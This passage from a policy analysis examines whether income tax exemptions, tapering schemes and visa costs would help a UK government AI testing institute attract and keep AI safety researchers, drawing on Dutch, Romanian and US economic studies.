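Moretti and Wilson also split the scientists by employer, and this finding matters most for government evaluators. Scientists at companies responded strongly to personal income tax, but those at universities and government agencies showed no detectable response. Moretti and Wilson suggest that academic and government scientists care less about money, since they chose jobs that usually pay less. The two economists also note that higher state taxes may fund better public universities, which would hide a response.

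This is a warning for any plan to use tax breaks to staff an institute, but it isn't conclusive. About 90% of the stars worked for companies and only 4% for universities, so the estimate for public employers rests on few people, and a modest response could have gone unnoticed. The test covers scientists who already had public or academic jobs, so it applies most directly to the people AISI recruits from universities. AISI also recruits from companies, where people have responded to tax but would take the biggest pay cut by leaving.

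### What an exemption would be worth at AISI

A recruit from abroad who joined AISI on £110,000, roughly the middle of its pay scale, would pay about £33,400 in income tax and £4,200 in National Insurance at the 2026–27 rates for England. She would keep about £72,400.

Now suppose Britain exempts 30% of her salary, or £33,000, from income tax but not from National Insurance. Her income tax falls to about £18,200, which leaves her £15,200 a year better off. Most of this, £13,200, is the 40% tax she no longer pays on the exempt £33,000. She saves the other £2,000 because Britain gradually withdraws its tax-free allowance from people earning more than £100,000, and the exemption brings her taxable pay below that level.

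She now keeps about £87,600, a rise of 21%. Without the exemption, she would need a salary of about £143,000, almost the top of AISI's scale, to take home that much.

The gap with the developers is much larger. A researcher at the bottom of Anthropic's London range takes home about £149,600, which is £77,200 more than the AISI recruit without the exemption and £62,000 more than she does with it. The exemption closes about a fifth of the gap, provided that Anthropic's recruits can't claim it too. Without the exemption, the AISI recruit's take-home pay would have to roughly double to match the Anthropic researcher's.

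The elasticities give a rough idea of how many more people would come. Suppose AISI would hire 20 people a year from abroad without a tax break, and has the money to hire more. With the Danish inventors' elasticity of 0.7, a 21% rise in take-home pay would attract roughly three more a year. The estimate of 1.23 for foreign superstars in Britain would imply about five more, and Timm and colleagues' Dutch range of 1.6 to 2.7 for ordinary professionals would imply seven to thirteen. The result for American academic and government scientists would imply none.

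All of these estimates come from other kinds of workers, so applying them to AI safety researchers is an inference. Some are also based on permanent differences in tax rates. A five-year exemption is worth less over a career than a permanent tax cut of the same size, so people who plan to stay in Britain for good should respond less than those estimates suggest.

### Why AI safety staff might respond less

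A tax incentive works only if it changes a decision that also depends on the work, colleagues and family. AI researchers seem to put the work first. In the autumn of 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 replied (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). Asked what would matter in deciding whether to move to another country, 91% chose professional opportunities and environment, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate, 60% personal relations, and 47% the ease of immigration or incentives to move.

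The survey had no question about tax. The closest option combined easier immigration with incentives, so at most 47% chose it because of the incentives. Respondents could also tick any number of reasons without ranking them, so the survey shows how common each reason was but not how much money would outweigh it. A researcher could rank professional opportunities first and still choose between two good laboratories on take-home pay.

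The respondents may not represent AI safety staff well, either. Only 17% of the researchers who received the survey completed it, and university researchers were more likely to respond. The survey also predates the field's current concentration in a few employers. An alignment researcher in 2026 who wants to study the most capable models needs substantial computing power and access to the models' internals, and few employers can offer both.

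This hurts countries with small institutes most. London has Google DeepMind's safety team and an institute that tests unreleased models, so a researcher who moves there gives up little professionally. If she moved to a country with the same tax break but only five evaluators and no agreements with developers, she would give up colleagues and access to models for an extra £15,000 a year. The tax break would probably work best in places that already attract researchers without it.

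### Why they might respond more

On the other hand, people who already accept lower pay for work they think is important may be closer to the point where rent and childcare decide whether they can afford to stay in the job. An extra £15,000 matters more to them than to a colleague on £260,000. They may therefore respond to money, although Moretti and Wilson suspected that academic scientists don't.

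Whether the mission makes a tax break more or less effective depends on how many people are close to undecided. A foreign specialist might have offers from both AISI and Anthropic in London, where only AISI's recruits can claim the exemption. Taking the AISI job costs her £77,200 a year in take-home pay without the exemption and £62,000 with it. The exemption changes her decision only if working for a public evaluator is worth between £62,000 and £77,200 a year to her. If it is worth more, she takes the job anyway, and if it is worth less, she turns it down even with the exemption.

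Nobody has measured how many such people there are. An institute could get some idea by asking candidates who turned down its offers what salary would have changed their minds. Asking them would be cheap compared with a tax break.

AI researchers are also willing to move. At least about five in six of those living in the UK gave themselves more than a 25% chance of moving to some other country within three years. Among researchers living outside the UK, 35% gave themselves more than a 25% chance of moving there, second only to the US at 58%. These answers don't commit anyone to moving, but they suggest that a larger share of AI researchers than of typical inventors would consider it, and a tax break can influence only people who would.

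### Visas as a cost of the same size

Tax rates can affect where people live only if they are free to move. In the working paper by Akcigit and colleagues, the number of top inventors of Russian origin in a country had no clear link with its top tax rate before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. After 1991, when Russians could leave, the elasticity was about 1.15.

Visa problems are far milder than Soviet exit controls, but AI researchers do complain about them. In the survey by Zwetsloot and colleagues, 69% of those living in the US and 44% of those in the UK called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there. The share was between 10% and 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. The British figure comes from only 54 people and covers the obstacles they saw for foreign researchers in general, so those 44% didn't necessarily have visa trouble themselves.

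In September 2025 a US presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new petitions for H-1B visas, according to the National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). Employers use these visas to bring in skilled foreign workers, and JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) notes that technology companies use them most. A visa lasts three years and can be extended for three more.

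The fee is close to the value of the British exemption, since saving £15,200 a year for five years comes to £76,000, or about $99,000 at $1.30 to the pound. Removing such a fee could therefore be worth as much to a foreign recruit and her employer as a five-year tax break, and the benefit would come at the start, when they are deciding.

The fee would also have been hardest on the employers least able to afford it. It applied to universities and nonprofit research organisations as well as companies, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Spread over a three-year visa, the $100,000 fee adds about 11% to the cost of an OpenAI alignment researcher paid $295,000 a year, but 28% to that of a nonprofit researcher paid $120,000. It did not affect the American testing centre, which hires only citizens.

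It is unclear how much the fee reduced hiring. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, calls it a significant deterrent, but that is a lawyer's impression, not a measurement. A district court in Massachusetts struck the fee down, and on 24 July 2026 an appeals court refused to reinstate it while the government appealed. Another court had found the fee lawful, and the proclamation was due to expire on 20 September 2026. Employers who expected the fee to disappear may have waited, so a fall in petitions during that year would be weak evidence of the effect of a permanent cost of the same size.

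### Where AI researchers have been going

AI researchers' migration patterns can change quickly. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tracks people who write AI papers or build new models and datasets. Net flow is the number who move to a country minus the number who leave. For the US, its twelve-month average fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

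Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a summary of the same data, describes this as an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of researchers moving to the US, including an 80% drop in the last year. But the data measure net flow, which also falls when more people leave, so arrivals may have fallen by less. Federal income tax can't easily explain the fall in net flow, because it changed far too little between 2022 and 2025. The visa fee can't explain most of it either, since it began only in September 2025. The fall is also far larger than the effect a 30% exemption would have at the elasticities above.

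Other countries' gains and losses don't match their tax breaks. Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea all give skilled foreigners large tax breaks, but in 2025 Denmark had an average net gain of 2.1, Italy was at zero, and the Netherlands and South Korea each lost about 1.8. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which don't tax salaries, gained 3.1 and 2.6. These numbers are small, and the Netherlands might have lost more people without its scheme, so the comparison is weak evidence against tax breaks. Britain has no broad tax break on foreign workers' salaries, yet it gained 5.2, more than any other country in the data except the US. Relative to the number of AI researchers already living there, its gain was slightly larger than America's.

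## Whether recruits stay when the tax break ends

Recruits become more useful to a government testing institute the longer they stay. An evaluator has to learn the institute's testing tools, the quirks of each developer's systems and, for some work, what intelligence agencies know about threats such as AI-assisted hacking. The highest level of British security vetting usually requires ten years of residence, so a recruit's five-year tax break could end long before she qualifies for the most sensitive work. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that slow and restrictive clearances can stop experts without a long history in Britain from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

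### A tax break that ended early

The best evidence on what happens when a tax break ends comes from the Netherlands. Until 2012, the Dutch tax break known as the 30% ruling lasted up to ten years, with a check after five. After complaints from border regions, the government then excluded people who had lived within 150 kilometres of the border before they were hired, including those who already had the tax break. Those who had arrived from 2007 on lost it at their five-year check, while earlier arrivals had already passed the check and kept it for ten years.

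In *Tax-Induced Emigration* (2023), Giarola, Marie and colleagues used this change to measure how many people leave when they lose a tax break. The affected recruits had moved years earlier, expecting ten years of relief, so the new rule could not have influenced who came. The economists knew each person's country of origin but not their town, so they concentrated on recruits from Belgium and Luxembourg, which lie entirely within 150 kilometres of the border. They dropped recruits from Germany and France, which lie only partly within that distance.

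That left about 960 affected people, who arrived from Belgium or Luxembourg between 2007 and 2011, in a sample of almost 47,000. The economists compared how long they stayed with how long recruits from farther away stayed, then compared that gap with the same gap among people who arrived between 2002 and 2006, whom the rule did not affect.

Losing the tax break shortened the average stay by 5.3 months, or 8%. The chance of staying more than five years fell by 13%, from about 51% to 44%. Around the end of the fifth year, the affected recruits were leaving at a rate about 50% higher than the others. The rate did not jump among earlier arrivals, who kept the tax break. When the economists repeated the analysis as if recruits from the Nordic countries had lost the tax break, they found no effect, which suggests that the method alone did not produce the main result.

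Many recruits left before their tax break ended. Of those who came from farther away between 2002 and 2006 and could keep the tax break for ten years, 41% stayed for five years and 27% for ten. If foreign evaluators behaved similarly, about a quarter would stay long enough to qualify for the highest British clearance.

### Who left and who stayed

The response depended heavily on pay. The table compares recruits by where their salaries placed them among all Dutch earners.

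| Position among Dutch earners | Monthly pay, 2012 euros | Fall in take-home pay | Change in average stay | Change in chance of staying over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th to 95th percentile | Up to 7,200 | 16% | −1.0 month (not significant) | −5% (not significant) |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 7,200 to 12,300 | 22% | −7.2 months | −11% (not significant) |
| Top 1% | Above 12,300 | 24% | −6.9 months | −18% |

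The top 1% lost only slightly more of their pay than the group just below them, so the size of the loss can't fully explain why only the top 1% became clearly less likely to stay past five years. In the group just below, most of the people who left early had moved country before, such as a Brazilian hired from Brussels. The reform shortened the stays of people who had moved before by nearly 14 months more than those of other recruits on similar pay. In a later version of *Tax-Induced Emigration*, Giarola, Marie and colleagues (2026) attribute the response entirely to the top 1%, which slightly oversimplifies these results.

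For the top 1%, the estimated elasticity is 1.48 to 1.74, meaning that the number of people leaving rises by about 1.5% to 1.7% for every 1% fall in the share of pay they keep. This measures the flow of leavers, which is much smaller than the number of people in the country. *International Labor Mobility* (Cremonesi Giarola, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, multiplies the elasticity by 0.668 to estimate the effect on the total number of skilled migrants, which gives roughly 1.0 to 1.2. The factor seems large for people who stay more than five years on average, so the true figure may be lower. The thesis also treats the results as upper bounds for larger countries, because the Netherlands is small and several of its neighbours offer tax breaks.

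The finding for ordinary earners is uncertain. Only about half of the 960 affected people earned too little to be in the top 5%, and the margin of error on their estimate runs from a stay almost five months shorter to one nearly three months longer, so their response could still be close to the overall average. *Migration and Tax Policy* (2024), a study of Finland's whole population, is consistent with the finding. It found that income tax had almost no effect on the average person's decision to leave, and only a small one even among very high earners. However, most Finns already live in their home country and have less reason to leave than a foreign recruit does.

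Losing the tax break shortened stays by similar proportions among recruits who married in the Netherlands (6%) and single recruits (9%). Those who married stayed longer on average, 86 months compared with 58, partly because people who stay longer have more time to marry.

### Where the leavers went and what the reform cost

Most people who left the Netherlands went back to the country they had come from. On average, the reform did not make recruits detectably more likely to move to another country with a tax break for skilled migrants. But among people in the top 1% who had moved country before, the chance of doing so rose by about 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 6%.

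Giarola and colleagues also estimated how cutting the tax break from ten years to five for every recipient would affect government revenue. Those who stayed would pay €497 million more tax, but earlier departures would cost the government €517 million. The net loss would be about €1.6 million a year, which is negligible beside Dutch income tax receipts of almost €67 billion.

That total is near zero mainly because recruits below the top 5% would pay about €258 million more, while the top 1% would pay about €270 million less. Shortening a tax break that went only to people on ordinary professional salaries would therefore have saved money if, as the calculation assumes, they did not leave. Cremonesi Giarola acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out people who would never have come for a five-year tax break.

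### Evaluators and researchers with better offers

The Dutch results seem partly reassuring for public institutes. In today's money, the top 5% of Dutch earners began at roughly £105,000 a year and the top 1% at £180,000, assuming 40% inflation since 2012 and an exchange rate of €1.15 to the pound. AISI pays £65,000 to £145,000, so its lower grades fall in the group with no detectable response, but its upper grades don't. If an AISI recruit on £110,000 lost a 30% exemption, her take-home pay would fall 17%, from £87,600 to £72,400, almost the same loss that ordinary earners in the Netherlands absorbed. Researchers at Anthropic's London office, who start at £260,000, are well inside the group that left.

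But an evaluator's pay is a poor guide to what she could earn elsewhere. The Dutch recruits' salaries probably reflected their other offers fairly well, since most of them worked for companies. An AISI evaluator may earn an ordinary professional salary while holding an offer from a developer for more than twice as much. She would resemble the Dutch recruits who stayed in salary but those who left in outside offers, and the study can't separate the effects of salary and outside offers.

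Losing the exemption would widen the gap between her take-home pay and the Anthropic researcher's from £62,000 to £77,200. Someone who has turned down an extra £62,000 a year for five years is unlikely to leave over another £15,200. This is an inference, but the people most sensitive to money would probably mostly have left before the exemption ended, or never have joined.

More importantly, the Dutch study measures only departures from the country, but an institute also loses people who change jobs without leaving the country. An evaluator who moved from AISI to Anthropic's London office would count as retained under that measure. Such moves may be common, since recipients of the Dutch tax break held between 1.5 and 1.9 jobs each on average. If an evaluator could keep the exemption after moving to a developer, it would help keep her in Britain but not at AISI. Limiting the exemption to public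 employers would give her a reason to stay at AISI, but only until it expired.

### Departures from government institutes

AISI and CAISI do not appear to publish staff turnover, so the evidence on how long their specialists stay is anecdotal. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, joined the institute from Google DeepMind in April 2024. About two years later he announced in *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website, that he would soon leave. He called it his favourite job to date, but he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and planned to start an alignment research nonprofit. A tax break would probably not have kept him, and his work will still contribute to AI safety, but outside the British government.

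Wallich also left AISI for a nonprofit, the US-based Constellation Institute. He says public pay is an often overlooked problem, along with rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff. Promotion rules are easier to change than the tax code, and changing them would help British staff as well as foreign ones.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has changed leaders too. It once listed Adam Beaumont as interim director and Jade Leung as chief technology officer, but by the end of November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Leung had become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A move like hers keeps expertise in government, so counting people who leave technical posts would overstate the loss.

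These cases involve senior people whose departures were visible, and they may not be typical. Before designing a tax break to keep staff, the British government could check AISI's records for whether foreign recruits leave sooner than British ones, and whether those who leave go abroad or to other employers in London. In the US, a tax break for foreign arrivals would have little effect on how long CAISI's staff stay, since they are all citizens. Some federal technical posts, such as those in the Tech Force, are also designed to be short.

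### Length, tapering and repayment

Extending the tax break would be an expensive way to keep recruits, because most of the people who benefited would have stayed anyway. Suppose AISI had hired 100 people from abroad on £110,000, and Britain extended their exemption from five years to ten. If they behaved like Dutch recruits below the top 5%, about 50 would stay past five years with the extension and 47 or 48 without it. The extension would cost £15,200 a year for each of the 50, or £760,000 in total. That is roughly £280,000 a year for each person who would otherwise have left, before counting the tax they pay. If the extension kept as many people as the Dutch margin of error allows, the cost would fall to about £100,000 each. In either case, AISI could probably do better by raising the technical allowance of the few people it most wanted to keep.

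However, cutting the tax break too far would reduce arrivals. In 2023 the Dutch parliament voted to lower the exemption in steps, from 30% to 20% and then 10%, each lasting 20 months. The research bureau SEO predicted that this would bring 15% to 20% fewer highly skilled migrants, according to *Cutting the 30% ruling will damage Dutch economy, report says* (Boztas, 2024). The government has since chosen a flat 27% for five years, which takes effect in 2027 and also covers people who arrived after 1 January 2024 (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Five years is also the typical length of stay, so a five-year tax break covers most of a typical recruit's time in the country.

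A taper could still be useful if it spread the same relief over more years. An exemption of 30% for three years, 20% for two and 10% for two gives the same total relief as 30% for five years, but shifts some of it from people who leave in year five to people who stay until year seven. It would also avoid a single expiry date, which matters to a small institute that hires in bursts because the Dutch departures bunched around the date when the tax break ended. It is unknown whether a taper would reduce departures or only spread them out.

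Whatever length the government chooses for the tax break, it should not change that length for recruits who have already arrived. The Dutch recruits expected ten years of tax relief but got only five. People who know on arrival that they will get five years might react less when the break ends, because they can plan for the lower income, or they might plan to leave then.

Making recruits repay the tax they saved if they leave early would do least to stop them from joining the employers that institutes worry about most. A recruit who left AISI after two years would owe £30,400. If she joined Anthropic, her higher take-home pay would cover that in about six months, or the company could pay it as a signing bonus. If she left for a university or a nonprofit, the debt could be a real obstacle. The tax authority would also have to collect the debt from people who had moved abroad. A bonus for completing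 three years would give recruits a similar reason to stay without creating a debt, though it would do less to attract someone who has to pay London rent in the first year.

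## Whether a tax break produces more specialists at home

The migrants in the Danish, Dutch and Italian studies already had their skills when they moved. A tax break that attracts such people changes where specialists work without adding to their total number. An employer such as the American testing centre, which hires only citizens, depends on people at home who train for the work, switch to it from another field or decide not to leave it. Whether tax relief can increase their number depends largely on how easily new people can enter the field.

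### When extra money only raises pay

Total spending on researchers equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) bases its criticism of American research policy on this identity. If government money raises spending by 20% and nobody new can do the work, average pay rises by 20% and the amount of research stays the same. An employer can still use the money to hire more people, but only by taking them from other employers.

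Suppose 100 AI safety specialists work in Britain for £100,000 each, and their employers have a fixed £10 million a year to spend on them. The government adds £2 million through a credit on their wages, raising total spending by 20%. How that increase divides between higher pay and more specialists depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the number of specialists when their pay rises by 1%. If pay is multiplied by p, the number of specialists is multiplied by p raised to the power of that elasticity, and the product of these two factors must equal 1.2.

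With an elasticity of 0.2, pay rises to about £116,400 and the number of specialists rises to 103. About £1.6 million of the £2 million goes to the 100 people who already did the work. With an elasticity of 2, pay rises only to about £106,300, the number of specialists reaches 113, and the original 100 receive about £600,000 of the subsidy.

An income tax exemption for specialists works in much the same way. If nobody new can enter the field, employers have no reason to change what they pay, and the existing specialists keep the whole tax cut. If many people enter, employers can fill posts at lower salaries and so get part of the benefit.

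The supply of specialists usually responds more over time, because training takes years. Romer put the cost of a doctorate at four to eight years of lost earnings. A student who began one because of a new tax break might finish after a five-year scheme had closed. To attract students, a government would therefore have to commit to the tax break for much longer than it would to attract people who already have the skills.

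Romer also considers the argument for research subsidies that money can buy equipment as well as people, and manufacturers can usually supply more equipment. He thought this a weak argument for subsidising research in general, since salaries made up most research spending and universities spent only 5% to 7% of their research budgets on equipment. AI safety researchers probably spend a larger share on computing power, so a subsidy might let the same people run more experiments. But a government that wants this can pay for the computing power directly, which costs far less than subsidising salaries as well.

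### What research subsidies did to pay

When the US government spends more on research, a significant part of the money goes into higher salaries, as Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He compared survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending. That spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, and Romer reports that, by Goolsbee's estimates, the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

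Differences between kinds of engineer make this more convincing. In *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a magazine article about the research, Postrel (1999) reports that federal spending had a major effect on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises. A general boom in demand for engineers would probably have raised pay in both groups.

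It is less clear how much of the money went into pay. Postrel writes that most of it did, but Goolsbee's own summary is more cautious. He estimates that conventional measures of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because they count higher pay as more research. On that estimate, higher pay would account for about 23% to 33% of the apparent increase in research, and the rest would be real.

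Employers who received no federal money also had to pay more. A computer manufacturer without a government contract, for example, still had to match the higher salaries of electrical engineers. Goolsbee concludes that government funding directly crowds out private research in this way. In AI safety, a wage credit for developers could similarly crowd out AISI's work by raising the salaries it has to match. AISI couldn't use the credit itself because it has no tax bill.

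Since 1994 the Netherlands has let companies reduce their tax bills by a percentage of what they pay their research staff. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, used company data from 1997 to 2004 to test whether this relief raised researchers' pay. They found that when the fraction of pay the scheme covers rises by a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%, researchers' pay rises by about 2% at first and 2.4% eventually (elasticities of 0.2 and 0.24).

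The effect on pay grew slightly over the eight years of data. It should have shrunk if the relief had drawn many new people into research, although eight years may be too short to capture students who changed their plans. The scheme did pay for some additional work. *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2008), an earlier version of the research, found a smaller effect on pay than on real research investment.

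Dialogic's *Evaluation R&D tax credit scheme 2011-2017* (2019), which covers later years of the same scheme, found that each additional euro of tax relief added about €0.70 to companies' research payroll in the short run and €0.90 in the long run. Payroll rises when a company hires more researchers or pays its existing ones more, so spending on additional staff probably rose by less than €0.90 per euro. The payroll figure alone can't show how much less.

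### Romania's exemption for programmers

Romania is the main case in which an income tax break for one occupation seems to have made an industry grow. In 2001 the government exempted programmers from income tax. According to Iovitu (2001), in *Tax-free IT wages coming "soon"*, the prime minister, Adrian Nastase, said the main aim was to stop programmers leaving for better-paid jobs abroad. He predicted that the exemption would practically double their wages.

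To qualify for the exemption, a programmer needed an eligible IT-related degree and an eligible programming job, and the employer had to be in the software industry and earn at least a minimum amount from creating software. A programmer in a bank's IT department would not have qualified. The economists Manelici and Pantea point out that the exemption therefore rewarded particular matches between workers and firms.

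Manelici and Pantea compared software firms with firms in other high-tech service industries that the exemption did not cover. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2001. By 2005, relative to 2000, the eligible firms had 24% more revenue and 13% more staff than the others. An independent member of parliament had proposed the exemption, and the government adopted it by emergency ordinance, so firms had little time to expand in advance.

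In 2013 the government added more degrees and industries to the list. The economists compared firms where the exempt share of staff jumped from under 5% to at least 20% with similar firms where it stayed under 5%. By 2015 the first group had 20% more revenue and 10% more staff than the second. This comparison is weaker than the one for 2001, because a firm's exempt share depends partly on whom it hires. A firm that was growing anyway and hired many young programmers could end up in the group that seemed to benefit.

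Both comparisons could also show a gain even if the country had no additional programmers. Suppose eligible firms employ 100 programmers in total, ineligible firms employ another 100, and six move from the ineligible group to the eligible one. The eligible firms then have 106 programmers and the others have 94, a gap of 13%, but the total is still 200.

Manelici and Pantea tested whether the whole industry had grown by comparing Romania with a "synthetic Romania", a mix of Central and Eastern European countries with similar income per person and IT sectors before 2001. They estimate that by 2015 revenue in Romania's IT sector was 6.52 times larger than in 2000 and employment 1.83 times larger. Both figures measure the sector's growth relative to other Romanian industries, beyond the same difference in synthetic Romania.

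Some of that result could have come from programmers leaving banks or telephone companies for software firms, or from firms changing their registered line of business to qualify, though not from programmers moving between software firms. The estimated effect of the exemption also includes the effect of anything else that favoured Romanian software firms over their neighbours after 2001.

This evidence doesn't show how many people became programmers because of the exemption and how many would have been programmers anyway, either abroad or for another Romanian employer. The distinction matters little to a country that wants a software industry, which it gains either way, but it matters more for AI safety, because only newly trained people add to the world's supply of specialists.

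There are some signs that training did not keep up. Twenty years after the exemption began, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2021), a German political foundation, described a shortage of skilled workers in Romania that it linked partly to the education system's insufficient capacity. IT pay was still rising steadily. The exemption may have kept programmers in the country and helped firms grow without leading universities to train many more programmers.

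Raw employment figures are a poor guide to the exemption's effect. Popescu-Predulescu (2024), in *Understanding the Need for Income Tax Incentives*, counts about 4,400 IT employees in 2000 and 144,300 in the first half of 2023, and concludes that removing the tax break would certainly harm the industry. But IT employment grew in many countries over those years. The paper's statistical analysis links employment to average IT pay, and since both rose for two decades, their close fit is weak evidence of the tax break's effect.

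### The end of the Romanian exemption

About 104,000 people, over half of Romania's IT workforce, received the exemption in 2023, according to the news outlet Emerging Europe. The government then limited it to the first 10,000 lei of monthly pay and abolished it from January 2025, according to PwC's *Fiscal amendments adopted by the Government* (2025).

By then the exemption was worth far less than Nastase had promised. Romanian employees paid 35% of their gross salary in social and health insurance, and income tax took 10% of the rest, or 6.5% of the gross salary. A programmer kept 65% of her gross salary with the exemption and 58.5% without it, so the exemption raised her take-home pay by 11%. Once the limit applied, she could save at most 650 lei a month.

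IT employment did not collapse when Romania limited its tax exemption for programmers. The number of IT staff fell by 10,477 in 2023 from a peak of 200,629, according to The Recursive's *Number of IT Employees in Romania Dropped by More Than 10,000*, but the limit can explain little of that drop because it took effect late in the year. In 2024, the first full year of the limit, the number rose to 195,929, according to Outsourcing Today's *IT&C remains key economic engine in Romania with 6.67% of GDP*. Nobody knows what it would have been with the full exemption. Programmers also still paid no tax on their first 10,000 lei in 2024, so the figures can't show the effect of abolishing the exemption completely.

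PwC surveyed employers in January 2025, just after the exemption ended, and only one in ten planned to adjust gross salaries, Rusu reported for a Romanian news site. That suggests workers had received most of the benefit, since they would bear most of the loss. However, the survey also covered construction and agriculture, which lost their tax breaks at the same time, and it recorded plans rather than what employers did. Employers also expected more staff to leave, which could force them to raise pay later.

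### How far AI safety resembles Romania in 2001

Romania already had people who could do the work. Its schools and universities had taught science and engineering well since the communist period, and many of its programmers were emigrating. Software firms could hire them as soon as lower taxes made it worthwhile to stay. The closest equivalent in AI safety is the large number of machine learning engineers and computer security specialists who do other work. OpenAI has been willing to hire safety researchers with no earlier experience in the field, which suggests that some of these engineers and specialists can switch quickly. If so, the supply of AI safety staff may respond to pay faster than the supply of physicists did.

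But many AI safety specialists are already very well paid. A Romanian programmer in 2001 was choosing between a low local salary and a higher one abroad, and the tax cut was large relative to the local salary. If Britain copied Romania and charged an AISI recruit on £110,000 no income tax at all, her take-home pay would rise by 46% to £105,800. That is still £43,800 less than a researcher at the bottom of Anthropic's London salary range takes home.

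Romanian software companies had work for more programmers because they could sell to customers abroad and foreign companies were moving programming work to the region. AISI, by contrast, can fill only as many posts as its budget allows. AI developers could expand, so a tax break for every AI safety job would probably add more staff at the developers than at AISI.

Britain is most like Romania in losing its own specialists. Akcigit and colleagues estimated a domestic elasticity of 0.37 for top British inventors. At that elasticity, an exemption that raised take-home pay by 21% would increase the number of British AI safety researchers in the country by about 7%. Of every 107 British researchers who received the exemption, 100 would have stayed without it.

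Defining the occupation would also be harder than in Romania, because AI safety has no degree of its own and its employers include companies, charities and ministries.

### Whether money changes the choice of career

Economists rarely have direct evidence on how taxes affect career choice, because the effect takes years to appear and many other things change in the meantime. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a mathematical model based on American patent records linked to the tax records of 1.2 million inventors.

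Income is highly concentrated among the inventors in those records. Inventors born between 1959 and 1962 earned a median of $114,000 a year in their forties, but the top 1% earned more than $1.6 million and received 22% of the group's income. The inventors whose patents were cited most, a rough measure of importance, were among the best paid.

In the model, people become inventors only if they have been exposed to invention as a possible career and expect to be better off in it than in another job. When people know their own ability in advance, the number of inventors is proportional to

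λ × (1 − τ)^1.26

where λ is the share of people exposed to the career and τ is the tax rate on inventors. The total value of their inventions is proportional to

λ × (1 − τ)^0.26

The exponent of 1.26 comes from how unequal inventors' incomes are. In the model, a 40% tax reduces the number of inventors by 48% compared with no tax, but reduces the total value of inventions by only 12.5%. The tax keeps out people who would be barely better off as inventors, and the model assumes they are also the least productive. Someone who can earn a million dollars a year from inventing will do so despite the tax.

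The formulas imply that the AISI exemption's 21% rise in take-home pay would bring in about 27% more people but produce only 5% more value. The average newcomer would therefore contribute about a fifth as much as the average person already there. This estimate is rough because the model describes inventors, not government evaluators.

Bell and colleagues' model applies the tax only to inventors. This simplification suits a tax break for AI safety staff well, because the break would leave taxes on other careers unchanged. A general income tax cut would make other careers more attractive too. But the model also assumes that salaries stay the same when more people enter, so it leaves out the effect that Goolsbee found.

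The model also assumes that pay is proportional to the value of the work, so the person whom a little more money would attract is always the weakest. This assumption fits public evaluators badly. AISI's staff accept much lower pay than they could get at a developer, and the most capable among them may be giving up the most. A tax break could therefore keep or attract excellent people, whereas in the model it would sway only the weakest. The value of evaluation work may also vary less from person to person than the value of patents does. An institute that has to test each new model before release needs a team of reliable people, and a tenth good engineer might be nearly as useful as the ninth. The model's conclusion applies better to alignment research, where a few ideas may matter far more than the rest.

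The paper also models people who can't predict their success when they choose a career. If luck explains most of the inequality and people dislike risk, a 40% tax reduces the total value of inventions by only 9.4%. Most of the tax falls on the lucky few after they become rich, and someone who might make $10 million is hardly put off by making $9 million instead. That reasoning fits a young researcher hoping for valuable shares in an AI company. It fits a public job less well, because the salary is modest and predictable and a recruit can count on the full value of a tax break when she accepts the job.

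### Early exposure and its limits

Exposure has a much larger effect than tax in the model. Raising the exposed share, λ, from 10% to 20% doubles the number of inventors and the value of their inventions, because the newly exposed people include as many brilliant inventors as those already exposed. Bell and colleagues based the effect of exposure on their earlier research on childhood. Children whose families moved to areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same kind of technology as the people around them. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women nearby did, but male inventors had no such effect on them. Moving a child from an area at the 25th percentile for inventors per person to one at the 75th would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%.

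The same reasoning can be applied to adults choosing a speciality, although nobody has tested it for AI safety. Suppose 1,000 people in a country finish suitable degrees each year, 200 of them have seriously considered AI safety, and 20 enter the field. By the first formula, a tax break worth 21% of take-home pay would add about five entrants. Introducing the field to another 200 graduates would add 20 if they responded as the first 200 did.

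The second 200 graduates would probably be less likely to enter the field than the first, because the graduates most interested in AI safety have often found it on their own. Bell and colleagues assume that exposure is unrelated to ability, which is more plausible for children, who don't choose where they grow up, than for graduates, who choose their courses. But even if the second 200 were only a third as likely to enter the field, they would add about seven people, slightly more than the tax break would.

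Childhood programmes are also too slow for this purpose. A ten-year-old who meets an AI researcher in 2026 would be ready to evaluate models in the late 2030s at the earliest. Bell and colleagues don't recommend particular programmes, and they leave for later research the question of how to provide exposure cheaply. They also say their data do not directly test their prediction about how exposure compares with tax incentives.

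### What universities and training programmes can add

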